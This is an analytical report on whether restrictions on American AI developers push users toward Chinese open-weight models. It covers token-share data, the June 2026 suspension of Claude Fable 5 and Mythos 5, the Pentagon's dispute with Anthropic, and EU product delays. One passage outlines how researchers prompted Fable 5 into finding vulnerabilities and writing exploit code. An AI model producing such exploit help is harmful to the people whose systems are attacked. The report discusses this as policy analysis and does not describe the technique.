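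The report's claims about Chinese strategy and stolen technology deserve more caution, because the chairmen had an obvious political interest in making those claims. The finding on the companies' motives is easier to accept because it matches what the companies had said in public before the committees investigated them, and because it makes their choices look commercially sensible, which does not help the case against them.

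### Candidate causes

Price is the cause with the most direct evidence. According to Park, Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading products of Anthropic and OpenAI. Input to DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million tokens, against $5.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though V4 Flash is a budget model and GPT-5.5 is a flagship. The savings can be large, since one organisation, according to 葉, had spent $500 million on Claude in a single month. The San Francisco start-up Lindy replaced Anthropic's tools entirely with DeepSeek V4. Companies that switch to save money will probably move their simplest work first, as DoorDash did. Patrick Kulp's interviews also cover the software company SmartBear, which was testing whether it could save money by sending some of its prompts to an open-weight model. Low prices also create new uses, such as an agent that reads an entire codebase every night,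 and these raise the Chinese share of tokens without displacing existing use.

Chinese state support works mainly through price and supply. The House report says that leading developers keep prices low despite heavy losses, with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. A year earlier, Stanford HAI found that DeepSeek appeared to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and that the government had mostly helped by creating favourable conditions, such as trained engineers and computing infrastructure. The accounts may differ because they cover different companies as well as different dates, since Stanford HAI lists state entities among the investors in Z.ai. American policy may also have lowered prices. Stanford HAI links the efficient designs of Chinese models partly to US export controls on advanced chips, which limited developers'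 computing power.

Open-weight models offer customisation and private hosting that closed models cannot fully match. Anysphere, for example, could train Kimi further and sell the result under its own name. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that interest in open models comes mostly from regulated businesses such as banks and hospitals, which need to keep data on their own systems, and from companies with enough traffic that the cost of each request matters. Any open-weight model offers these advantages, so they explain why somebody leaves Claude for an open model but not why that model is Chinese.

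Performance and the shortage of strong American open-weight models help explain why people who use open models choose Chinese ones. On Arena, a site where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024. Chinese models took the lead in total downloads about eight months later. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use, because people choosing among open models tend to take the best one. Meta's models accounted for 37.4% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025 and none by August, after the release of Llama 4.

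The strong open-weight models that American companies did release provide the closest thing to a test of this explanation. Lambert and Brand compare each model with the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. Six months after release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as that benchmark. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 19 times as many after two weeks and 11 times as many after two months. DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 stayed below the benchmark throughout. Users evidently have no fixed preference for Chinese models, and a good American open model can win many of them over. Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, so a further test is under way.

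The remaining possible cause is restrictions on American models, for which the evidence consists mostly of individual cases and opinions. Hugging Face and Andrew Ng's team both turned to Chinese models when American ones would not finish security work. 葉 reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said the suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed the risk of relying on a single supplier. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen acknowledged that companies might want an alternative to a few proprietary models. In a July news story reposted on Slashdot, a committee aide said companies and cyber defenders had to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap Chinese ones. The aide's phrase combines price and restrictions,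 and there is far more evidence for price as a cause.

Limited access to foreign AI services may also have helped DeepSeek spread in some countries. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026), which estimates use from the company's own product data, found DeepSeek strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, with a low share in North America and Europe. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) puts DeepSeek's estimated market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, and notes that American services face restrictions or access to foreign technology is limited in these places. Lack of access is a plausible cause of this pattern, but DeepSeek's chatbot is also free and the default on many phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers. Where access is the cause, the barriers include sanctions, companies' commercial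 decisions and the local government's own censorship, none of which is a safety measure by a careful developer.

### How much of the growth is displacement

Nobody has measured how much of this growth comes from safety restrictions, but the evidence suggests the share is small. The best-documented corporate uses of Chinese models are customer service, ordinary coding and stock-taking, which safety filters rarely block. If refusals and access limits were the main cause, the models should have gained most in sensitive work such as security testing, and the gains should have followed new restrictions.

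The timing also counts against restrictions on American models as the main cause. Chinese models had at least 30% of American companies' OpenRouter tokens in every week from February 8, 2026, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview only in April, and the shutdown of Fable 5 came in June. Chinese models' unbroken weekly lead over American ones on OpenRouter, which reached 30 weeks in November, also began before the shutdown, around the end of April. Even if every point gained between February and the mid-year peak of 46% came from those two restrictions, which is implausible, they would explain only about a third of the peak share.

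This calculation leaves out users whom ordinary refusals may have pushed away all along. Companies' own accounts suggest that such users are few, but executives may find it easier to talk about saving money than about needing a model that refuses less. A better estimate would need records of what people did immediately after a refusal. American developers can see some of this behavior but have little reason to publish the data.

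Models with a small share of ordinary use can also account for a large share of dangerous use. The House report describes breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese penetration-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. The attack's traffic would be too small to notice in a weekly total of 210 trillion tokens. Whether the attack counts as displacement depends on what the attacker would have used if American models had been less restricted.

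### Whether closed weights count as a restriction

The estimate changes a great deal if an American company's decision to keep its weights closed counts as a restriction, as it does in the literal sense. Users who switch to Chinese models for customisation or private hosting would then be escaping a restriction, and much of the movement toward those models would be displacement.

A company's safety policy displaces users who leave in search of open weights only if the company would otherwise have released its weights. Companies also keep weights closed so that they can sell access. Mozilla estimates that open models handle roughly a third of AI use but earn only 4% of the revenue, which is reason enough for a company with expensive models to keep them closed. Baidu also defended closed models, until competition from open ones led it to change its position in June 2025.

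Meta is a more difficult case because it had a popular open model and then moved away from open releases. Kulp notes that the most popular open-weight models have come from Chinese companies since Meta sidelined Llama. Yet Llama's share of OpenRouter traffic had fallen to zero by August 2025, even though anyone could still download it. Most of its users switched to better models, and a restriction cannot explain why they left.

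Keeping weights closed for safety reasons is a restriction, and a fair analysis has to include whatever it displaces. A Chinese open-weight model should then be compared with an American open-weight model, whose safeguards users could also remove, and not with the closed service that the company sells. For deliberate misuse, the relative risk of the Chinese model would be close to 1 if the two models were equally capable. Critics can get an alarming figure by multiplying the high displacement rate of people who want open weights by the high relative risk of leaving a monitored service. But that displacement rate applies if the company could have published its weights, while the relative risk applies if it would have kept them closed anyway.

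## What users did when access to a careful developer was cut off

Chinese models gained users over more than a year, while prices and quality were also changing, so researchers cannot use the totals to isolate the effect of any one restriction. A sudden cut-off is easier to study because they can compare the weeks before and after it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models. This is the closest thing to an experiment on displacement from a careful developer, although a rival launched a product the same week, which makes much of the comparison unreliable.

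### The order of June 12

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend their own systems. At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026, carrying Bloomberg's account) reports that Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

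Lutnick gave his reason in general terms, warning of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Karen Freifeld of Reuters, which had a copy of the letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics. Anthropic understood from officials that they were worried about a jailbreak.

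Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the worry to researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, into writing code that showed how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, a foreign agency could have immediately obtained this particular help from a Chinese company, so the order did not delay it. The order could only have delayed access to the stronger hacking abilities that Fable 5's safeguards still blocked, and by the end of June nobody had reported a general method for unlocking those.

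Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Two weeks later Lutnick allowed approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had more than 100 names, a source told Reuters in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The new filter also blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one.

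The shutdown harmed organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend their systems. No rival sold an equivalent, so there was little displacement and they went without the tool for two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

### Where the traffic went

The most detailed public record of switching comes from OpenRouter. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article about the shutdown, reported each developer's share of prompt tokens (the text that users send, without the answers) for the four weeks of June. Multiplying these shares by the weekly totals gives the volumes in this table, in trillions of tokens.

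| | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 4.6 (19.1%) | 6.0 (20.7%) | 5.7 (17.7%) | 5.6 (17.6%) |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 (4.7%) | 2.1 (6.7%) |
| OpenAI | 0.8 (3.4%) | 0.8 (2.9%) | 1.4 (4.3%) | 1.4 (4.5%) |
| DeepSeek | 6.9 (28.9%) | 7.1 (24.5%) | 8.1 (25.3%) | 7.1 (22.1%) |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost, but the traffic volumes make that hard to believe. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by only 0.3 to 0.4 trillion tokens from its peak, depending on rounding, and at the end of June it was still a trillion tokens higher than in the week before Fable 5 was released. GLM-5.2 gained 2.1 trillion. Even if every token Anthropic lost had gone to GLM-5.2, more than four fifths of that gain would have come from elsewhere.

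The tally lists GLM at zero for early June, but its daily figures show the previous version, GLM-5.1, processing about 63 billion tokens a day. The weekly shares seem to count only GLM-5.2, which took over roughly half of GLM-5.1's traffic, so Z.ai's real gain was closer to 1.9 trillion tokens a week.

The weekly totals also look too small. Eight developers account for almost 100% of the traffic in the first two weeks, which leaves almost no room for Moonshot AI, Alibaba and the many others on OpenRouter. GodelNumbering (2026), in *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share*, also used OpenRouter's data and found about 6 trillion tokens a day in mid-June, or around 42 trillion a week. That count includes the models' answers, which explains some of the difference but probably not all. The percentages are therefore less reliable than the volumes. OpenRouter warns that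 its rankings leave out requests users keep private and do not measure users or spending.

### Other causes in the same weeks

Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, and it reached outside services on June 16. Its price was about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.8's, according to *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), a monthly report on the requests that the software company Vercel routes for its customers. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's strongest widely available model once Fable 5 was no longer available.

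From June 13 to June 15, Fable 5 was off and OpenRouter's customers did not yet have GLM-5.2, which helps to separate the effects of the shutdown and the release. Z.ai's traffic fell on those three days, to 42, 36 and then 50 billion tokens a day. Two of the days were a weekend, but the Monday was also below the usual 63 billion. Traffic then jumped to 262 billion on June 16 and 600 billion on June 17, so the increase followed the release, not the shutdown. Some people who lost Fable 5 may have considered GLM-5.1 too weak and switched as soon as something better appeared, in which case both events were necessary.

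Kimi K3 provides a second check because Moonshot AI released it on July 16, by which time anyone could use Fable 5 again. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) ranks Kimi K3 eighth among all models on Vercel's service on the last full day of July, about two weeks after its release. GLM-5.2 ranked eleventh in the last week of June, also about two weeks after release, and reached seventh on its best days. A Chinese open-weight model could evidently grow about as fast without an American shutdown.

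People who lost access to Fable 5 could also switch easily to another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had been on sale for four days, counting the day of the order, and in that time Vercel's customers sent it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. Almost all of those customers had been working without Fable 5 a week earlier. Going back to Opus 4.8 meant changing one line of code. Switching back was not displacement, because Anthropic still handled the requests.

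Vercel's monthly figures fit this explanation. Anthropic processed 32% of the tokens on the service in both May and June, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). Its share of spending fell from 65% to 61% while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%, which might suggest that the most expensive work moved to OpenAI. But Fable 5 did not exist in May, so losing it cannot explain a fall below May's level unless customers also gave up other Claude models in protest or as a precaution. Anthropic's share of spending was also 61% in April, so the May figure may have been unusually high.

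Some of the work probably went to OpenAI. Its traffic on OpenRouter rose by about 0.6 trillion tokens in the week after the shutdown, more than Anthropic lost from its peak. A programmer who moves from Claude to GPT-5.5 is still using a closed model, so the risk is probably about the same. Arguments about displacement tend to assume instead that users leave a careful American company for a less careful Chinese one. OpenAI became a slightly more limited alternative in the last days of the shutdown, because on June 26 it restricted its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

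Token counts also overstate how much work GLM-5.2 has gained. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the model uses about 42,000 tokens per task, compared with 41,000 for Opus 4.8 and 16,000 for GPT-5.5. A task that moves from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 therefore adds more than twice as many tokens to Z.ai's total as it removes from OpenAI's. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI models, cites similar figures and notes that GLM-5.2 used far more tokens than its predecessor.

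### An estimate of the displacement rate

Nobody knows how much work Fable 5 would have done without the government's order, or how much of that work the order moved to other developers, but we can use the table to set some rough limits.

The estimate of Anthropic's loss depends on how much traffic it would have had without the shutdown. It lost about 0.3 trillion tokens a week if its traffic would have stayed at its June 9–15 level, about 0.5 trillion if it would have kept its pre-Fable share of a growing total, and about 1 trillion if it would have kept its higher launch-week share. Z.ai gained about 1.9 trillion in the same period. So the shutdown could explain at most about half of Z.ai's growth, and only if all the traffic Anthropic lost went to Z.ai rather than to OpenAI, Google or anyone else.

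The displacement rate is the share of Fable 5's work that moved, which most commentary on the episode does not clearly distinguish from the share of GLM's growth that came from the shutdown. The displacement rate could still be high. If Fable 5 would have handled about a trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter, roughly what Vercel's ratio of 22 requests to 100 implies, losses of 0.3 to 1 trillion would mean a displacement rate of 0.3 to 1. The true rate could also be below 0.3, because Anthropic was already losing ground to cheaper models. Estimates from this episode therefore cover nearly the whole possible range. The data are enough to reject GLM's rise as a measure of displacement, but not to determine the actual rate.

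The data also don't cover the users Lutnick was worried about, since a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to send its requests through OpenRouter.

### After the models returned

Most of the lost work came back quickly. On Vercel's service, Fable 5's daily volume returned almost exactly to its level before the shutdown, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. Vercel concluded that the work had returned with different customers. This does not establish that the original customers were lastingly displaced, because Vercel did not say how many of the June teams returned. If 100 teams had tried Fable 5 in June, and all of them had come back along with 900 new ones, nine in ten would still be new.

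Spending by American companies doesn't show a move away from Anthropic either. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses records from Ramp's expense platform, found that 43.5% of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. However, Ramp's records cover American businesses, and the order was aimed at foreigners.

Foreign customers had more reason to change their plans, because a single letter could switch off a service overnight and they had to plan for that happening again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated access to a model over the internet as an export, and that its published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggested that it was not one. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. According to S&P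 Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

President Emmanuel Macron of France warned at the G7 summit in June that Europeans would not buy American models if they feared Washington might cut them off, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). He was also arguing for wider European access to Mythos-class models, so the warning was partly a bargaining move. Displacement of this kind would take years to show up in procurement decisions, and a three-week window would miss it. The technology analyst Poe Zhao, whom Chen and Soni interviewed for Reuters, expected developers to send some work to Chinese models without abandoning American ones.

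### Countries that American laboratories do not serve

A permanent cut-off gives users longer to adapt and leaves them no other model from the same company. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, Russia or several other countries. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API requests from unsupported regions, which many Chinese developers had been relying on. Z.ai, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud promptly offered free tokens to developers who switched to their models. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any company more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions, wherever that company operated. This mainly affected overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms.

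In both cases the likely substitutes were domestic, and Chinese developers had good reason to advertise them. It is unknown how many of the blocked users took up the offers and how many got around the block through resellers or foreign accounts. Fable 5's users could return to Opus 4.8 in June, while a Chinese start-up that lost access to OpenAI lost all of OpenAI's models. Displacement to another developer was therefore probably much higher among the blocked Chinese companies, whose only other choices were to evade the block or do without.

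Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek has 56% of the market in Belarus, which gives a rough ceiling on how much AI use can move to DeepSeek when people lack access to American services. If normal access would have kept DeepSeek's share as low as it is in Europe and North America, then the barriers moved about half of the AI use in Belarus to DeepSeek. The true figure is probably lower, because some Belarusians would have chosen DeepSeek anyway. Other products hold the remaining 44%, so many people find an alternative to DeepSeek even where American companies offer little or nothing.

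Chinese models also spread quickly where no cut-off applied. Chen and Soni report that these models gained most in developing countries and in countries close to Beijing. American companies serve much of the developing world. *Quantitative Analysis* cites an estimate by RAND, an American research organisation, that the Chinese share of the global market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of DeepSeek's release of its R1 model. The list of countries that American laboratories served did not change in a way that could explain this jump.

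### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government ended its relationship with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Freifeld reports that the government retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist. The Defense Department labelled it a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

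OpenAI took on some of the work. At the end of February, it announced that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The contract language it published allowed the department to use the models for all lawful purposes, and tied the limit on autonomous weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy.

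The cause is much clearer here than in June, because both sides said openly why they had parted. But the displacement rate depends on what counts as the restricted activity. If it is the whole contract, nearly all of it could move, since the Pentagon was not going to stop using AI. If it is only the two uses that Anthropic refused, the rate depends on whether OpenAI permits them. If OpenAI's limits hold, the department has a new supplier but still lacks an American laboratory willing to do what Anthropic refused to do. In that case, Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, but the refusal did not increase the harm.

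OpenAI's limits are weaker in one respect because they are tied to current law and policy, which the government can loosen. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that would hold even if the law changed. A cautious reader would therefore put the relative risk above one for autonomous weapons, though how far above depends on future US government decisions. The uses would also take place on classified networks, so outsiders may never learn whether the activity Anthropic refused has reappeared.

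The break-even formula leaves out the losses from blacklisting. A developer can estimate in advance what it would lose with one contract. But a government that also labels the developer a security risk can drive away contractors who never wanted the forbidden uses, and their ordinary work then moves along with the Pentagon's. Other developers considering similar limits can see what happened to Anthropic, and some may decide not to set them.

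## AI products withheld, delayed or blocked in the European Union

In June 2026 a government made an American company cut off its foreign customers. In the European Union, companies have usually chosen to withhold their products themselves and blamed a law. Most of the laws involved protect personal data or competition and were not written to make AI models safer, though people who think regulation drives AI elsewhere often cite these cases.

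News reports tend to use the same words for products that are withheld, delayed and blocked. A company withholds a product when it keeps it off the EU market without giving a release date. It delays a product when it launches it there later than elsewhere. A regulator blocks a product when it orders a company to stop offering it or to stop handling people's data. Users probably respond differently to each. Someone who expects a feature in a few weeks has little reason to look for a substitute, while someone who loses a tool in the middle of a project has to find another way to work that day.

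The table lists the main cases. The GDPR (General Data Protection Regulation) is the EU's privacy law. The DMA (Digital Markets Act) is a competition law that puts extra duties on the largest technology platforms, which it calls gatekeepers.

| Product | Event | Dates | Gap | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy only | Blocked | April 1 to 28, 2023 | 4 weeks | GDPR |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Delayed | March 21 to July 13, 2023 | 16 weeks | GDPR |
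| Meta AI assistant | Delayed | April 2024 to March 2025 | 11 months | GDPR |
| Google's AI Overviews in search | Delayed | May 2024 to March 2025 | 10 months | None specified |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | Delayed | September 24 to October 22, 2024 | 4 weeks | None specified |
| Meta's Llama models that read images | Withheld | From September 2024 | Open-ended | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones and iPads | Delayed | October 28, 2024 to March 31, 2025 | 5 months | DMA |
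| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Delayed | December 9, 2024 to February 28, 2025 | 12 weeks | None specified |
| DeepSeek's app, Italy only | Blocked | From January 30, 2025 | Open-ended | GDPR |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Withheld | From September 14, 2026 | Open-ended | DMA |

### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

In June 2024 Apple announced that it would withhold three features from EU devices, including Apple Intelligence and iPhone Mirroring. Apple Intelligence is a set of tools for writing, summarising and image-making, and iPhone Mirroring lets people operate their phone from a Mac. Apple said the Digital Markets Act (DMA) could force it to weaken the security of its products. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones five months after American ones. In September 2025 Apple also held back live translation through its AirPods earphones and published a statement on the DMA's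 effects on EU users. Live translation arrived in the EU that December.

The dispute is over Article 6(7), which the European Commission says requires a gatekeeper to give other companies access to the same operating system features that its own services use. A new Siri that can read a user's screen and act inside apps therefore raises the question of whether rival assistants may do so too.

Apple delayed the EU launch of Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant it presented on June 8, 2026. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple blamed regulators for rejecting all its proposals for launching the assistant while "safely supporting other virtual assistants". Stan (2026) reported in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that the proposals included a system called a Trusted System Agent and an 18-month rollout, and that Apple gave no timeline for a European launch.

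The Commission rejected this account the next day. "Absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products in the EU", its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, according to Geo News (2026). He said Apple had failed to develop ways of opening its system that met EU privacy and security standards. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, he also said Brussels had refused only an 18-month exemption from the duty to open the system. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the dispute by video with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, on June 30. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the launch was still blocked afterwards. In August, *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) reported that a question-and-answer page from the Commission still contradicted Apple's version. European iPhone owners have been waiting since Apple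 released its new software on September 14.

Both accounts can be true. The DMA attached a condition to the launch, Apple chose not to launch on those terms, and the Commission would not waive the condition. Apple also had a commercial reason to resist, since the rule would help its competitors.

Apple made Siri AI available to EU users on its Mac computers and Vision Pro headset, but not on the iPhone or iPad. The GDPR and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, apply to an assistant on a Mac just as they do to one on a phone. The Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA, but not the Mac's. The DMA, a competition law, therefore explains the difference, and the case is not evidence about the effects of AI safety rules.

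Apple's security concern still has some merit. An attacker who took over an assistant that can read messages and operate apps could do a lot of damage, and if Apple has to admit other companies' assistants, the phone's security will depend partly on how careful those companies are. The law could therefore move activity to less careful developers by requiring access, which is the reverse of the usual argument, but nobody can test this while the feature is unavailable.

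### Data protection and the other delays

Google opened Bard to Americans and Britons in March 2023 and planned to bring it to the EU in June. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin, said it had not received enough information about the chatbot's privacy protections. Google launched Bard in the EU a month later with some added privacy controls.

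Meta's delay had more to do with training data. Meta had planned to train its models on European adults' public posts, but it paused the plan in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. Meta said that without this data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate assistant, so it would not launch Meta AI there for the time being. When the assistant arrived in March 2025, it could only chat in text, and Meta had not trained it on EU users' data. The regulator let the training go ahead two months later, after Meta made changes that included clearer notices and an easier way to object.

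The Llama models are a different case because Meta offered them as downloads. The terms for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, withheld rights to its image-reading models from individuals living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same exclusion, which covered every model in the family because all of them could read images. People in the EU could still use products that others had built with the models. The exclusion therefore restricted developers, although most of the harm that a privacy law is meant to prevent falls on users and on people whose data was used in training.

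OpenAI and Google were vaguer about their other delays. OpenAI said it had to meet local requirements before it could offer its voice mode and Sora in Europe. Some of the wait may have been an ordinary staged rollout, since companies often launch in one market first, and outsiders cannot distinguish that from legal caution without seeing internal documents. Anthropic's Claude chatbot, for example, did not open to Europeans until May 2024.

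### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, objecting that the company had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy on April 1, 2023, and restored it on April 28 after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of one's data. No neighbouring country did the same, so researchers could treat the shutdown as a natural experiment and compare Italians with people elsewhere in Europe.

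Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban within weeks of its start. They used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. They mainly measured whether a user published a release, which is a finished version of a program for others to install. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release on a given day fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. They found no effect among users who listed no organisation.

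The 50% figure needs care because releases are rare. Only about 2.4% of affiliated users publish one on a given day, so the roughly 960 such users in the Italian sample would normally publish around 46 over the two days. The finding amounts to about 23 fewer releases than expected. Broader measures of coding activity showed no significant change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky then replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. Overall output did not change significantly, although Italians became about a third less likely to close a reported software problem on a given day. Less experienced users, those with accounts from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two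 business days of the ban. One possible reason is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in early 2023, and beginners lost time because they couldn't spot the errors.

A third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), points the other way. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the ban. Beginners' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered a month after ChatGPT came back, while more experienced groups showed no significant loss. The longer window is an advantage, because much programming work takes more than four days. But the two teams measured output and experience differently, and because they disagree about beginners, neither estimate is strong evidence alone.

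What Italians used instead matters more for displacement. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for attempts to get round the block in both of their papers. On April 3, the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52.2 points on Google's index. The average rise over the week was 20.6 points. Use of bridges, which are unlisted entry points to the anonymity network Tor, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. The searches don't show that people used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, and some people may only have been curious after reading the news.

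Anyone who got around the block was still using OpenAI's model, so this evasion weakened the restriction without moving users to another developer. For the Garante, that may have been no better than if they had switched, since OpenAI kept collecting their data while believing they were somewhere else.

There is little evidence that users switched to other products. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that Claude and Bard remained accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues checked the launch dates and found that neither was yet open to the Italian public. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model and was then in public preview, was a more realistic alternative.

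The other candidate was GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types. If Italians had moved to it, their output should have fallen less in the programming languages that Copilot fully supported. Bonabi's team found that output fell by 5.2% in projects using those languages and by 8.5% in the rest, and concluded that there was no substantial switching. Switching would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference is well within the margin of error, so the test cannot rule out a modest amount of switching. Their check on VPNs is weaker because it assumes that few people had found a way round the ban in its first week, when searches for VPNs jumped.

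A 6.4% fall in output suggests that many programmers went without a chatbot during the ban in April 2023, when they had few alternatives. A similar ban today would probably move far more people to other chatbots, since a dozen capable ones are now easy to access.

### The block on DeepSeek

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted DeepSeek's chatbot, a service usually described as a destination for displaced AI activity. The chatbot had just become one of the most downloaded apps in the world, and the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this answer wholly inadequate and on January 30 ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

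In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent German users' data to China unlawfully. The two American companies then had to decide whether to remove it.

These actions restricted DeepSeek's app but not its models. Anyone in Italy could still download the weights or use a copy hosted by a European company on its own servers. This suited the Garante's purposes, because a model running in Milan does not send data to China. The actions made no difference to misuse, however, since a downloaded copy answers the same questions wherever it runs.

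### Where European users went

Nobody has tracked what Europeans did while they waited for these products, so the evidence is indirect. In most cases in the table, the product eventually arrived, and people who had waited got a later version of it. European iPhone owners who also have a Mac can already use Siri AI on the Mac without switching developers.

Users who did not wait most likely went to another American product. ChatGPT was available in the EU for nearly the whole period, so a person who could not use Meta AI in WhatsApp could ask ChatGPT instead. For most purposes, the relative risk of that switch is close to 1. Apple's assistant is harder to replace, because a chatbot app on an iPhone can answer questions but cannot act across the phone as Siri can.

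The French developer Mistral was the obvious European alternative for users who could not get American products. Its Le Chat app passed a million downloads within two weeks of its launch in February 2025, helped by President Macron's recommendation on television, but no withheld American product explains that timing. Microsoft estimated that the Chinese service DeepSeek had a low share in Europe in 2025, the year when several of these delays ended. This suggests that large numbers of Europeans did not move to DeepSeek's app, though the estimate misses people who use Chinese models through other companies' products.

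Developers shut out by the Llama licence had the strongest reason to switch, since the exclusion was open-ended and the alternatives were good. Alibaba had released Qwen2-VL, an open-weight model that could read images, a few weeks before Llama 3.2, and Mistral had released a similar model, Pixtral. Both had versions under permissive licences that European companies could use. Some European work built on Qwen since then should probably count toward the displacement rate, but it would be hard to separate from work by people who chose Qwen because it was better or cheaper.

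### Whether development left Europe

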